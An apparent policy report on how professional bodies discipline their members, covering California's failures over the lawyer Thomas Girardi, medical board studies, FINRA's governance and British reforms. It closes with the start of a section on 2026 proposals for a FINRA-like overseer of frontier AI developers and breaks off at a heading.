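In 1970 an American Bar Association committee led by Tom Clark, a former Supreme Court justice, investigated the profession's own disciplinary systems and called the situation "scandalous" (recounted in Levin 1998, *The Emperor's Clothes and Other Tales*). The committee found that some disbarred lawyers were practicing elsewhere. In small communities, disciplinary agencies left prominent lawyers alone, and agency members would not make findings against people they knew socially. Many agencies had no staff to investigate or prosecute anyone.

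The Clark committee wanted each state to centralize discipline under its highest court, and most states did so, at least formally. By the mid-1990s the highest court appointed the disciplinary board in at least 31 states, and 41 state agencies had full-time disciplinary lawyers. Agencies dismissed more than 90% of complaints without investigation in the 1970s, but in 1996 they investigated 54%.

In 1992, the *McKay Report*, from a second American Bar Association (ABA) commission, concluded that most states and the ABA had adopted most of Clark's recommendations, and that over half the states now held disciplinary hearings in public. The commission also wanted complaints to be public from the day someone filed them, as they already were in Oregon. The ABA's delegates rejected that and kept complaints confidential until an agency found probable cause, but they accepted alternatives to discipline,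 such as diversion, for minor misconduct.

California had more money for discipline than most states. According to Levin, its bar spent $29.7 million on discipline in 1995, up from $1.1 million in 1974. By 1995, the bar had been receiving complaints about the lawyer Thomas Girardi for more than a decade.

### Forty years of complaints about Thomas Girardi

Girardi was one of the best-known trial lawyers in California. He won hundreds of millions of dollars for injured clients, raised money for politicians and advised governors on whom to appoint as judges. The state bar opened 205 disciplinary matters about him over 40 years, with allegations that included theft, perjury and misuse of client accounts, according to Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg's *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023).

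Another law firm exposed Girardi in December 2020, when it accused him of embezzling settlement money due to clients in a case over the 2018 Lion Air crash. A federal judge in Illinois froze his assets that month. The California state bar filed charges in March 2021, Girardi didn't answer them, and the state supreme court disbarred him in June 2022. This was his first public discipline. In 2024 a jury convicted him of stealing $15 million from clients, according to Fortney and Zirke's *Addressing Perceived Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Attorney Discipline*.

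The state bar commissioned two inquiries into why it had failed. Alyse Lazar, an outside lawyer, reviewed 115 old case files, and another 15 were missing. She found that staff had closed many cases without a full investigation or despite facts that justified discipline. She also found serious weaknesses in how they examined large client accounts. But she found no evidence in the files that Girardi had improperly influenced anyone.

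The law firm Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg then looked beyond the files, interviewing 74 witnesses and obtaining financial records from Girardi's bankrupt firm. It concluded that his connections had more likely than not affected how the state bar handled complaints against him. At least nine former state bar employees or board members had ties to Girardi or had accepted gifts, meals or travel from him while they served.

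The bar employee closest to Girardi was Thomas Layton, an investigator whose daughter was Girardi's goddaughter. While Layton worked for the bar, Girardi's firm paid him, his wife and their business over $600,000 and gave him a company credit card. The State Bar of California later put the total, including gifts, at over $1 million. As far as those who later investigated the bar could tell, Layton made no decisions in the disciplinary cases against Girardi. But Murray Greenberg, a disciplinary lawyer, helped close several of those cases, and he had attended Girardi's parties without disclosing it. The bar's executive director, Joseph Dunn, fired two senior disciplinary lawyers while they were pressing for serious charges against Girardi.

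Corruption only partly explains how the cases against Girardi were handled. People with conflicts of interest closed eight of the 130 cases against him on record by January 2021. His reputation for influence may have affected other cases, and at least once he used his connections to discourage people from complaining. But many of the errors Lazar found could have occurred in a case against any lawyer with a large and complicated client account.

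Her review also shows a limit of inspecting case files. The files showed that staff had closed cases wrongly, but not that some staff had accepted gifts from Girardi.

### Why California closed cases too early

The Girardi scandal led the legislature to order the State Auditor's 2022 review, which found similar failures in cases against other lawyers. One lawyer, whom the auditor did not name, drew 165 complaints between 2014 and 2021, many about withholding clients' files or settlement money. The state bar sent private letters or simply closed the cases, and the lawyer kept a clean record.

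Another lawyer repeatedly failed to pass on settlement money to clients until they complained. Each time the lawyer paid, the client withdrew the complaint and the state bar closed the case. Staff decided to examine the lawyer's bank records only after receiving more than ten such complaints. The records showed that the lawyer had taken nearly $41,000 from several clients. The auditor also reviewed 33 other cases in which the client had withdrawn or settled the complaint, and found evidence of misconduct in seven.

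Private measures were meant for minor violations. Between 2010 and 2021 the state bar closed about 22,600 cases with private measures and 11,200 with public discipline. More than 700 lawyers each had four or more cases that ended in a private measure.

The auditor partly blamed pressure to work quickly. Earlier audits by the same office had criticized the state bar's backlog, and the bar's executive director said that attention from the auditor and the legislature had helped make the backlog the bar's main concern. A supervisor who judges an agency by its number of unfinished cases gives its staff a reason to finish them badly. Doing so may have been self-defeating in California, because lawyers who received only a private letter often drew further complaints.

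### What changed, and what did not

Some reforms came before the scandal. A 2017 law moved the state bar's trade-association work to a separate private body and stopped lawyers from electing board members. The legislature, the governor and the state supreme court now appoint all thirteen members, seven lawyers and six non-lawyers, according to the California Assembly and Senate Committees on Judiciary's *The California State Bar*. Most of the failures in Girardi's case occurred under the old arrangement.

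After the scandal, the state bar tightened its rules on gifts and conflicts of interest. It limited when staff could close a case because the client had withdrawn the complaint, and told them to look for patterns in earlier complaints. It also began a training and reporting program for lawyers who hold clients' money. Banks' reports of overdrawn client accounts fell from 1,402 in the 2023 fiscal year to 738 in 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The bar credits the program for the drop. That is plausible, but the total was also below 1,000 in 2021, before the program began.

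In the 2025 fiscal year the state bar opened a record 21,205 cases, 17% more than the year before, but the number of lawyers disciplined fell from 229 in 2024 to 154. The bar also filed slightly more cases in its court than the year before, so the number of lawyers disciplined may rise again. But cases that reach the court now take an average of 757 days, up from 517 in 2020.

The bar expanded its diversion program, which resolved 745 cases in 2025, including 319 by warning letter. The program is limited to minor misconduct by lawyers who seem to pose little risk, and monitoring usually lasts 270 days. The program is more careful than the old practice of sending letters without clear criteria, but its outcomes are still private, and it is too early to know whether they prevent further misconduct.

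The California bar estimated that it would need about 30 more staff to carry out the auditor's recommendations, according to the ABA Journal's *California bar overlooks patterns of ethical wrongdoing, report says*. A later state law instead directs the bar to seek a 15% staff vacancy rate by April 2027.

### Repeat offenders and their next jobs

The research on repeat offending is old and patchy. Levin cites a finding that, among New Jersey lawyers whom the courts disciplined but did not disbar for stealing from clients, 27% stole again. Another researcher found that 75% of Michigan lawyers who received reprimands were repeat offenders. Both figures predate 1998, and the second is hard to interpret without knowing how long the researcher followed the lawyers and what counted as a repeat offense.

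More recent figures use different measures. In California, nearly 26% of lawyers who received a warning letter in 2019 were investigated over a new complaint within two years. The state bar had sent the letters to prevent misconduct, though an investigation doesn't prove that any occurred. In Illinois, 15% of the lawyers sanctioned in 2024 had been disciplined before, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration Disciplinary Commission's 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The share of disciplined lawyers who offend again is a different figure, and finding it would require following all the lawyers Illinois disciplined in the past and counting how many offended later.

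Nobody appears to have tracked disciplined lawyers into their next jobs, as researchers have done with brokers. Moving to another state can help a lawyer escape a bad record. California's auditor reviewed 32 cases about discipline in other jurisdictions, and in ten of them the state bar took at least a year to learn of the discipline. The ABA runs a national database of public discipline, but the state bar wasn't checking it regularly. Even when the state bar knew about discipline elsewhere, it sometimes did little. In one case, California sent only a private warning letter to a lawyer whom another state had permanently barred from practice.

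### Race

In 2019 the State Bar of California published a study by George Farkas, an education professor, of 116,363 lawyers, 95% of those admitted in the state between 1990 and 2009. Farkas counted how many the state had put on probation or disbarred by 2018. The table combines figures from the State Bar's *Racial Disparities in Attorney Discipline Fact Sheet*, MacLeod's *Consideration of Recommendations to Implement Changes to Address Key Findings* (2020), and Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline*.

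| | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| At least one complaint | 46% | 32% |
| Ten or more complaints | 12% | 4% |
| Put on probation | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Disbarred or resigned | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The gap in discipline was no longer statistically significant once Farkas accounted for other differences, including how many complaints and investigations each lawyer had faced and how often they had hired a defense lawyer. The state bar could still be biased, because its own staff decide which complaints to investigate. If they investigated Black lawyers more readily for the same conduct, adjusting for the number of investigations would hide the bias. MacLeod, a state bar official, added that the gap might mean the bar was too lenient with other lawyers rather than too harsh with Black ones.

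In 2020 the bar began hiding closed complaints from its staff after five years if they had led to no discipline. It wanted to stop weak old complaints from making a lawyer look guilty. But two years later the auditor criticized the bar for overlooking patterns of similar complaints, and in Girardi's case staff needed to notice a long series of dismissed complaints. The bar could reduce this conflict by keeping old allegations of theft visible and hiding only less serious ones.

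A follow-up study of about 122,000 lawyers from 2018 through 2023 found that Black and white lawyers had come close to parity in probation and disbarment, according to Charles River Associates' *Calif. bar touts reduction in racial disparity in atty discipline* (2025). The State Bar of California's *State Bar Study Shows Recent Progress Reducing Discipline Disparities* adds that Latino lawyers now had lower disbarment rates than white lawyers. In the bar's figures for the 2025 fiscal year, however, Latino lawyers made up 6% of active lawyers but 12 of the 69 disbarred, or 17%. This is a small sample, but it is a reason not to consider the problem solved.

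### Small firms

Lawyers who practice alone receive a large share of discipline; in Illinois they were 60% of those sanctioned in 2024. This could happen even if enforcement were fair. Solo lawyers often handle divorces, criminal charges and injury claims for individuals, who have more at stake emotionally than a company does and fewer other ways to put pressure on a lawyer. They also have less office help to keep track of deadlines and accounts. But an agency with little money may find them easier to prosecute than a large firm, and some of its staff may be biased against them.

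The studies disagree on how much of the gap remains after accounting for such differences. In California's 2019 data, the gap shrank substantially but remained statistically significant for probation. Among 639 lawyers who faced complaints in a Canadian province, researchers found that practicing alone raised the risk of prosecution mainly during a recession and for lawyers with five to nine years' experience. According to *Exploring Lawyer Misconduct* (Piquero, Meitl and colleagues, 2016), some American state reports have found no greater risk for solo lawyers.

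Piquero and colleagues examined 213 complaints that the Florida Bar resolved in 2001–02. They found that factors other than the legal merits were related to which complaints staff sent forward and which lawyers the grievance committee wanted to sanction. But the sample was small and came from a single year.

Even the results of California's 2024 study are in dispute. Davis Vanguard's *Structural Inequalities Persist in California Attorney Discipline Process* (2025) reports that 41% of complaints against solo lawyers went to investigation, and that solo lawyers were more than twice as likely to be investigated as lawyers in large firms or government. In the state bar's summary of the same study, the average across all settings is about 35%, and the rate for solo lawyers is only slightly higher. The bar commissioned the study and should know what it measured, but it has an interest in looking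 fair. A better comparison would match solo and large-firm lawyers accused of the same conduct on similar evidence.

### What private sanctions hide

Researchers can rarely make that comparison because so many outcomes are private. In 2003, 40% of the lawyers sanctioned nationally received a private sanction. Levin argued in a later article that this secrecy makes it hard to measure repeat offending, tell whether diversion works, or check whether agencies treat minorities and small firms fairly. In a study that uses only public discipline records, a lawyer with three private reprimands will be counted as a first offender.

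Some states lack the data even for their own use. Arizona surveyed its lawyers about fairness in 2023 because it lacked the administrative records to analyze actual outcomes, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *Perceptions of the Disciplinary Process* (2024).

An agency can let researchers study its closed cases without publishing lawyers' names, as California did for Farkas. Keeping unproved complaints confidential is reasonable, since an angry client could ruin an innocent lawyer's reputation, but the argument is weaker when there are hundreds of complaints against one lawyer. California's bar refused to release its records on Girardi until the Los Angeles Times sued.

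### Do lawyers judge better than doctors?

The national totals offer little support for Allensworth and Gallagher's view that legal skill makes lawyers better than doctors at disciplining their peers. In 2018 the reporting states suspended or disbarred at most 1.6 lawyers per 1,000. In 2017, by Oshel and Steinbrook's count, medical boards took at least 1.4 serious actions per 1,000 doctors. That count includes actions other than suspensions and revocations, so the real gap may be wider. Neither figure measures whether the penalties fit the misconduct.

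Legal skill should matter most at a hearing. California is the only state with a separate court of professional judges for lawyer discipline. According to the legislative committees' staff, 89% of the cases closed there ended with a penalty. The rate may be high partly because the state bar files only its strongest cases.

The judges can still disagree widely about a penalty. Drexel Bradshaw managed an elderly client's assets and used about $150,000 of them to have her house repaired by a construction company he secretly controlled. The state bar charged him in 2016, and the hearing judge recommended disbarment. The court's review judges cleared him in 2018, then recommended a six-month suspension after the state supreme court told them to reconsider. The supreme court finally protected the public by disbarring him in July 2025, nine years after the bar charged him.

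Girardi's case supports the opposing argument, that lawyers protect their own, but California's bar wasn't lenient with every lawyer. Chima Anyanwu, a Black solo lawyer, won $64,000 for sixteen homeless people and paid them all what they were owed. He then went abroad and left his own $4,000 fee in the client account for five weeks. For this and two other small violations, he received a 30-day suspension and two years' probation, according to Fortney and Zirke. While the bar was investigating him, it closed seven cases against Girardi. One comparison can't prove a pattern, but this one looks more like favoritism toward a powerful man than loyalty to lawyers in general.

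Experienced disciplinary lawyers were among the people who closed Girardi's cases, and their knowledge of procedure didn't prevent favoritism toward him. Because most of the complaints never reached a judge, checking his bank records and asking staff about their ties to him would probably have protected his clients more than a better-run hearing.

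## Does putting outsiders or the government in charge improve enforcement?

Adding a few public members to a board run by practitioners doesn't seem to make it stricter. Hiring more staff and facing a government that could plausibly take over the work probably do. Outsiders have rarely controlled the discipline of American doctors or lawyers, so the best evidence of their effect comes from Britain, which took medical discipline away from doctors. British tribunals impose severe penalties more often than the American board that researchers compared them with, but Britain changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much the outsiders contributed.

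### Why an industry body investigates too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a mathematical model of an SRO that enforces rules against fraud. The SRO decides how often to investigate its members and how heavily to punish the ones it catches. The members then compete for customers, who know how strict the SRO is. The SRO aims to make its members as well off as possible.

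When investigations are rare, customers have to pay members enough to make honesty worthwhile, because someone who earns little from honest work has little to lose by cheating. Competition doesn't push prices below that level, because customers suspect that a member who charges less intends to cheat. Lax enforcement therefore raises the income of every member, including those who would never cheat.

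In this example with invented numbers, a broker can gain $1,000 by defrauding a customer. If the SRO investigates, it always finds the fraud, and the broker loses his fee and pays another $3,500. His work costs him $500, so competition would normally push his fee down to $500, and getting caught would cost him $4,000 in all. The expected penalty that deters him is the chance of detection multiplied by this loss. If the SRO investigates one account in four, the expected penalty is 25% of $4,000, or $1,000, which just cancels the gain. If it investigates only one in five, the expected penalty drops to $800 and fraud pays. To deter fraud, customers who foresee this must raise the fee to $1,500. The broker then has $5,000 to lose, so the expected penalty is again $1,000.

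The broker stays honest either way, but with fewer investigations he earns an extra $1,000 on each account. If an investigation costs the SRO $2,000, raising the investigation rate from 20% to 25% would cost an average of $100 per account. Customers would pay $100 to save $1,000, but the brokers who control the SRO would rather keep the higher fee.

If a government agency could also investigate, at $4,000 a time, it could supply the missing five percentage points for $200 per account, which is still far less than customers would save. If the agency is ready to do this, the brokers will lose their extra fee whatever the SRO decides, so the SRO may as well do the investigations itself at half the cost, and the agency never has to open a case. DeMarzo and colleagues find more generally that the threat of government enforcement makes the SRO do just enough to keep the government out.

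The threat has to be believable, though. If each government investigation cost $30,000, the extra investigations would cost $1,500 per account but save customers only $1,000, so the SRO could safely ignore the agency.

In the laboratory experiment *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, people behaved as the model predicts. Government oversight largely offset the SRO's market power, even when the government was the less efficient investigator. This supports the reasoning, but an experiment can't show whether a real agency would carry out its threat or whether a real industry would lobby to weaken it.

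Self-regulation could even leave customers worse off than having no SRO. Customers can punish a bad result by taking their business elsewhere, which requires few resources but sometimes hurts an honest seller. An investigation requires more but penalizes only people who cheated. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) show that an SRO's investigations can displace punishment by customers, benefiting members at their customers' expense.

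### Medical boards that changed over time

American states have changed the structure of their medical boards at different times, which makes it possible to test some of these ideas. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen (2010) used data on 65 boards from 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003 to examine whether a board disciplined more doctors after its structure changed, compared with boards that stayed the same. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between states, which are a serious problem for simple rankings.

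When a board became independent, it took 1.66 more disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, an increase of almost a quarter over the average. Each extra board member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 1.14 more actions, and each extra full-time employee per 1,000 doctors with 0.28 more. The share of non-doctors on the board made no measurable difference. Neither did state funding, which gives legislators some influence over a board.

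These boards became independent of other state agencies, but doctors still mostly ran them. They became stricter when officials had less say, which is the opposite of what capture theory predicts. Law and Hansen think that by the 1990s doctors had their own reasons to want discipline. Malpractice suits, bad publicity and insurers that questioned doctors' decisions were threatening the profession's reputation and freedom. Boards' rates of discipline had already risen eightfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s.

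The result on independence is less reliable than the result on staff because it depends on a small number of boards. The number of independent boards only varied between 44 and 48. In the main analysis, independence was associated with more restrictions on licenses but not with more suspensions or revocations. The effect of staff is modest. A board with 20,000 doctors would have to hire 20 more people to get about six more actions a year, though the new staff would presumably do other useful work too.

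The finding about outsiders needs the most caution because no board in the study had a majority of non-doctors. On most boards, non-doctors held between 10% and 30% of the seats. Law and Hansen believe that boards usually decide by near-unanimity, which would give even a few outsiders some influence, but they had no data on voting rules. Their study is fairly good evidence that adding another public member or two achieves little, but it can't show what would happen if outsiders were in charge.

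At least two other empirical studies address the question, with conflicting results, though Allensworth and Gallagher call this study the only one. Dolan and Urban studied 1960 to 1977 and found more discipline where non-doctors took a larger part, but they didn't adjust for lasting differences between boards. Lillvis and McGrath's *Directing Discipline* (2016) extended Law and Hansen's data to 2006 and found considerably less discipline where boards had a larger share of outsiders.

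### When legislators pay attention

Lillvis and McGrath mainly wanted to know whether boards respond to politicians. They used legislators' votes to score each state legislature from liberal to conservative, assuming that liberals want more regulation. A legislature's ideology had no clear effect on discipline by itself, but it mattered when one party controlled both chambers and the governor's office. Under those conditions, a fairly large but not unusual liberal shift was associated with about 1.7 more disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, or roughly 22 more a year for an average board. A conservative shift was associated with fewer actions.

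The effect was clear in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures, such as California and New York. The estimated effect was also large in the other states, but too imprecise to rule out chance. So the study supports the idea that a capable legislature can influence a board, but it doesn't prove that a part-time one can't.

| Change | Law and Hansen, 1993–2003 | Lillvis and McGrath, 1993–2006 |
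|---|---|---|
| Board becomes independent of other state agencies | More discipline | More discipline |
| More board members per doctor | More discipline | More discipline |
| More staff per doctor | More discipline | Usually more discipline, with incomplete data |
| Larger share of non-doctors | No clear effect | Less discipline |
| State funding of the board | No clear effect | – |
| More liberal legislature | – | More discipline when one party controls the state government |

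California's medical board came under such pressure after the Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 that 0.1% of the doctors practicing in southern California had written prescriptions linked to 17% of the area's prescription drug deaths. The board did not generally look for such patterns. In April 2013 two legislators threatened to dissolve it unless it improved quickly, and a bill proposed to move its disciplinary work to the attorney general. The board promised to fill 14.5 vacant positions and train its investigators to search the state's prescription database.

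This is close to the threat in the DeMarzo model. Legislators had wanted tougher enforcement for almost a decade, but until 2011 the governor belonged to the other party, appointed the board's members and cut its budget. The threat became credible when the new governor supported it. It also helped that the board's sunset review was due.

The two studies' findings can both be true. A board may work faster if it doesn't need a health department's permission for each decision, and still respond when the legislature threatens its existence. But both studies count disciplinary actions, including reprimands, and neither measures harm to patients. Political pressure can also push a board to do less, so whether more political control improves enforcement depends on the politicians who use it.

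### Moving investment advisers to the states

A study of investment advisers comes closer to measuring harm. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) uses a change made by the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The Act moved mid-sized advisory firms from SEC to state oversight, while larger firms stayed with the SEC.

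Clients' complaints against the firms that moved rose by 30% to 40% of their usual rate, compared with the firms that stayed. The increase was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources, among firms with past complaints, and among firms that mostly served less sophisticated clients. Congress moved firms based on their size, not their conduct, so the change of regulator is a reasonable explanation for the difference. A complaint isn't proof of harm, but it comes from the client, so a lenient regulator can't lower the number simply by punishing fewer people.

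Both sets of regulators are government agencies, so the study doesn't compare government with self-regulation. It shows that government regulators can differ a lot from one another and, like the work on medical boards, suggests that resources matter.

### FINRA's public majority

FINRA has had a majority of public members, which no medical board in Law and Hansen's study had. The SEC imposed the change that led to this majority. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq market and policed the dealers who traded there. In August 1996, after the odd-eighths scandal, the SEC found that the NASD had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules properly, and that Nasdaq's dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

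The NASD accepted 14 obligations to settle the case. One required substantial representation of the public and others from outside the industry. Another protected an internal audit office that reports to a committee with a majority of these outsiders. The order also brought in professional hearing officers and gave the NASD's staff control over which cases to investigate and prosecute.

Because all this happened together, we can't separate the effect of the public majority from that of the other reforms. The later record suggests the public majority wasn't enough by itself. The repeat offenders that Egan and colleagues counted, and the thousands of complaints that arbitrators erased, date from years when the board already had many public members. A board with an industry majority might have been even more lenient, but we have no comparable SRO to check this against.

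### The proposal to give the industry a majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA filed a proposal to end the public majority on its board, and the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists the official notice on November 10. In July 2026, public governors outnumbered everyone else on the board by one. The proposal would shrink the board to between 13 and 20 people, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The largest would have ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive.

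Industry governors could also hold the majority on the executive, finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six.

FINRA argues that a smaller board would be more efficient, that more kinds of firm would have a voice, and that the board would benefit from more industry expertise. In a fact sheet published with the filing, it says the main reason for the 1996 rules is gone, because the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006 and no longer had a market of its own to protect. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA also points to safeguards that would remain: professional staff control enforcement, adjudication is independent, and the SEC supervises everything.

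The SEC also found that the NASD had failed to enforce rules against its own members, so the point about Nasdaq is valid but incomplete. FINRA's members still have an interest in lenient enforcement. The point about staff is also fair, but the board oversees the staff, and people from the industry already hold most of the seats on hearing panels.

The change to the nominating committee may matter more than the one or two extra board seats. If industry governors controlled that committee, brokers would largely choose the outsiders who oversee them, and could easily favor people who don't cause trouble.

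Opponents have weak legal grounds. The SEC can't reject a lawful rule, and the Securities Exchange Act requires only fair representation of the members and at least one governor who represents investors and the companies that issue securities, not a public majority. But FINRA also needs the SEC to release it from the 1996 obligation on the makeup of its board and committees, and has separately asked for this. The SEC probably has more freedom to refuse that request.

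The research gives no clear reason to expect enforcement to collapse if the proposal succeeds. But FINRA is asking to remove the public majority, a safeguard that followed a proven failure, and the gains it promises are mostly in efficiency. The SEC could reasonably ask for evidence that the public majority has caused a real problem.

### Handing FINRA's work to the SEC

Some members of Congress instead want the SEC to take over FINRA's powers to write rules, examine firms and punish them. Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, has proposed this in the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act. She complains that investors end up in an "industry-run private justice system". The bill has made little progress, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*.

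Some of its support comes from the people FINRA regulates. Larry Shumbres, who runs a technology company that serves financial firms, told The Daily Upside that advisers, brokers and asset managers would all prefer to answer to the SEC, partly because it has fewer rules. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that a government regulator would be stricter.

The other difficulty is the SEC's capacity. Jon Glass, a compliance consultant, questioned whether it would have the money and expertise to take over FINRA's examinations, which industry fees now pay for. Hundreds of people left the SEC in 2025. It brought about 90 enforcement actions against investment advisers and their representatives in fiscal 2025, down from 130 the year before. If Congress moved FINRA's work to the SEC without also moving FINRA's money and staff, investors could easily end up with less protection.

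A weak SEC is also a problem if FINRA survives. In the DeMarzo model, the SRO works hard at enforcement because the government is ready to step in. If the SEC can't afford to take over, FINRA's members have less reason to fear that it will, although the SEC keeps its other powers over FINRA.

### How British doctors lost control of discipline

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which dates from 1858, used to work much like an American medical board. Doctors elected its members, and it both wrote the profession's rules and judged the doctors who broke them. A series of scandals destroyed public confidence in it. Two surgeons in Bristol kept operating on children despite evidence that too many were dying, and over 30 of those deaths were avoidable. Two psychiatrists abused female patients over twenty years and retired without facing GMC discipline. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered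 hundreds of his patients, and the GMC struck him off its register only after a court had sentenced him to life in prison.

The government's inquiry into the Shipman case found that the GMC consistently put fairness to doctors above the safety of patients when its procedures left room for discretion. The inquiry recommended clear standards for every stage of a case and a separate body to judge cases. The government adopted much of this, and Allensworth and Gallagher want American states to copy the result.

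Doctors now hold only half the seats on the GMC's governing council, and the Privy Council, a formal body of government advisers, appoints everyone on it. The GMC still investigates complaints. After an investigation, two GMC employees, at least one of them not a doctor, must agree whether to close the case, give a warning, accept the doctor's promise to change, or send the case to a hearing.

A separate organization, the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, runs the hearings. A panel usually consists of a lawyer as chair, one other non-doctor and one doctor. Members apply for the job, receive pay and several days of training, and must attend a refresher each year. They decide first what happened, then whether the doctor is fit to practice now, and finally what penalty to impose. Detailed public guidance sets out which facts make a case more or less serious, and steers them toward suspension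 or removal for sexual misconduct. A doctor whose case reaches this stage can't avoid the hearing by negotiating a settlement.

Another public body, the Professional Standards Authority, reviews every decision and can appeal to a court if it thinks a penalty is too light. American patients seldom have anyone to do this for them. Tennessee's health department did something similar when it challenged the nursing board's lenient order against the nurse who had prescribed one patient the equivalent of 51 pills a day. A court overturned the order on procedural grounds. In 2022 a new panel took away the nurse's advanced license and permanently banned her from prescribing controlled drugs, though she could still work as a registered nurse.

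The British system is less transparent than Allensworth and Gallagher suggest. They write that the GMC handles less than a third of serious complaints privately, but the figures they cite for 2023 show that it concluded 632 of 842 cases, or three quarters, in private.

### Britain and Tennessee compared

Allensworth and Gallagher compared Tennessee's disciplinary cases from 2016 to 2020 with 218 British tribunal cases from 2019 and 2020. Severe penalties are again those that stop a doctor from practicing.

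| | Tennessee | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Severe penalties, all cases | 56% | 88% |
| Severe penalties, sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Severe penalties, fraud | 63% | 89% |
| Hearings that ended in revocation or removal from the register, 2016–2020 | 4.8% | 27.5% |
| Complaints, 2018 | 1 for every 7 doctors | 1 for every 30 doctors |
| Serious penalties, 2018 | 1 for every 535 doctors | 1 for every 1,300 doctors |
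| Serious penalties per 100 complaints, 2018 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

In one way, the comparison makes Tennessee look stricter than it is. Its severe penalties include voluntary retirements, and its revocations are usually temporary, whereas removal in Britain is close to permanent. A doctor removed there has to wait five years before applying to return, and only two of the 13 who applied in 2019 succeeded.

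Other features of the comparison make Britain look stricter. The GMC resolves minor cases before they reach a tribunal, while Tennessee's total includes doctors who received only a public reprimand. British tribunals would therefore have a higher share of severe penalties even if both systems treated identical cases the same way. This must explain some of the 32-percentage-point gap, but nobody has worked out how much.

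Per doctor, Tennessee is stricter than Britain, imposing serious penalties about two and a half times as often. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that Tennessee probably has more misconduct to punish. British doctors in a public health service have less to gain from selling prescriptions or performing needless operations, and Britain hasn't had an opioid crisis like America's. This explanation is plausible and fits Tennessee's far higher rate of complaints. But complaints also depend on how easy it is to complain and what patients expect, and neither place has a separate count of misconduct.

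Allensworth and Gallagher also contrast Michael Lapaglia, whom the Tennessee board let back into practice, with Katie McAllister, a Scottish doctor. McAllister gave a friend an opioid painkiller and a sedative in 2015, and the friend died that night. A court acquitted her of homicide but convicted her of drug offenses. A tribunal suspended her in 2017 and required her to prove that she was fit to return. The GMC then found evidence that she had misled the tribunal, and in 2020 a new panel reviewed her whole history and struck her off the medical register.

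That is a much more careful process than Lapaglia's panel followed. But doctors had the majority on three of the six panels that dealt with McAllister over the years, so better information and clear guidance may have mattered more than the presence of outsiders.

Researchers could study this within Britain. In the six months before the March 2020 lockdown, non-doctors had the majority in 71% of tribunal cases, and doctors had it in most of the others. If the tribunal service assigns panels without regard to how serious a case is, comparing penalties in the two groups of cases would show how an outside majority affects them when training, guidance and procedure are the same.

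Harsher decisions aren't always better. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor, was working on a badly stretched ward when a six-year-old boy died of an infection, and a jury convicted her of manslaughter. A tribunal suspended her for a year rather than striking her off, partly because of the hospital's failures. The GMC, which could then also appeal against lenient decisions, persuaded a court to strike her off in January 2018. A higher court restored the suspension that August. The case made many British doctors furious, and some said they would now be afraid to admit mistakes. If they meant it, patients could lose some of the safety strict discipline is supposed to give them.

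### Solicitors under the Legal Services Act

England and Wales also reduced lawyers' control over their own discipline. The Law Society used to both represent and regulate solicitors, the lawyers who deal directly with most clients. The Legal Services Act 2007 required it to separate the two jobs, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority took over regulation. The Legal Services Board oversees the Authority and must have a non-lawyer chair and a non-lawyer majority. An independent tribunal hears the most serious cases, though two of the three people on a typical panel are still solicitors.

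This arrangement has more outside control than lawyer discipline in most American states, but it didn't prevent a very large theft. In October 2023 the Solicitors Regulation Authority shut down Axiom Ince, a firm that had grown quickly by buying bigger ones, after more than £60 million of clients' money had gone missing. In 2024 a review for the Legal Services Board concluded that the authority had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. In 2025 another review criticized the authority's slow response to warnings about SSB, a firm that brought compensation claims for homeowners. When SSB collapsed, many of its clients faced large legal bills for claims they had thought were risk-free.

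The Legal Services Board investigated its own system and published the results, which American courts don't often do, but by then the money was gone. Axiom Ince's regulator was already independent of the profession. It still failed to protect the firm's clients because it didn't examine the accounts early enough, and California's bar failed in the same way with Girardi's.

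## What do current proposals for AI oversight borrow from these bodies?

Four proposals from 2026 would put frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, under a body modeled on FINRA's general structure. Only one explains in any detail how the body would punish a company. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. The largest companies have signed a voluntary accord that carries no penalties, and most of the binding American rules written for frontier developers come from a few states.

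Interest in such a body grew after June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). Companies wanted predictable rules, which a permanent body seemed likely to provide.

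### Four versions of a FINRA for AI

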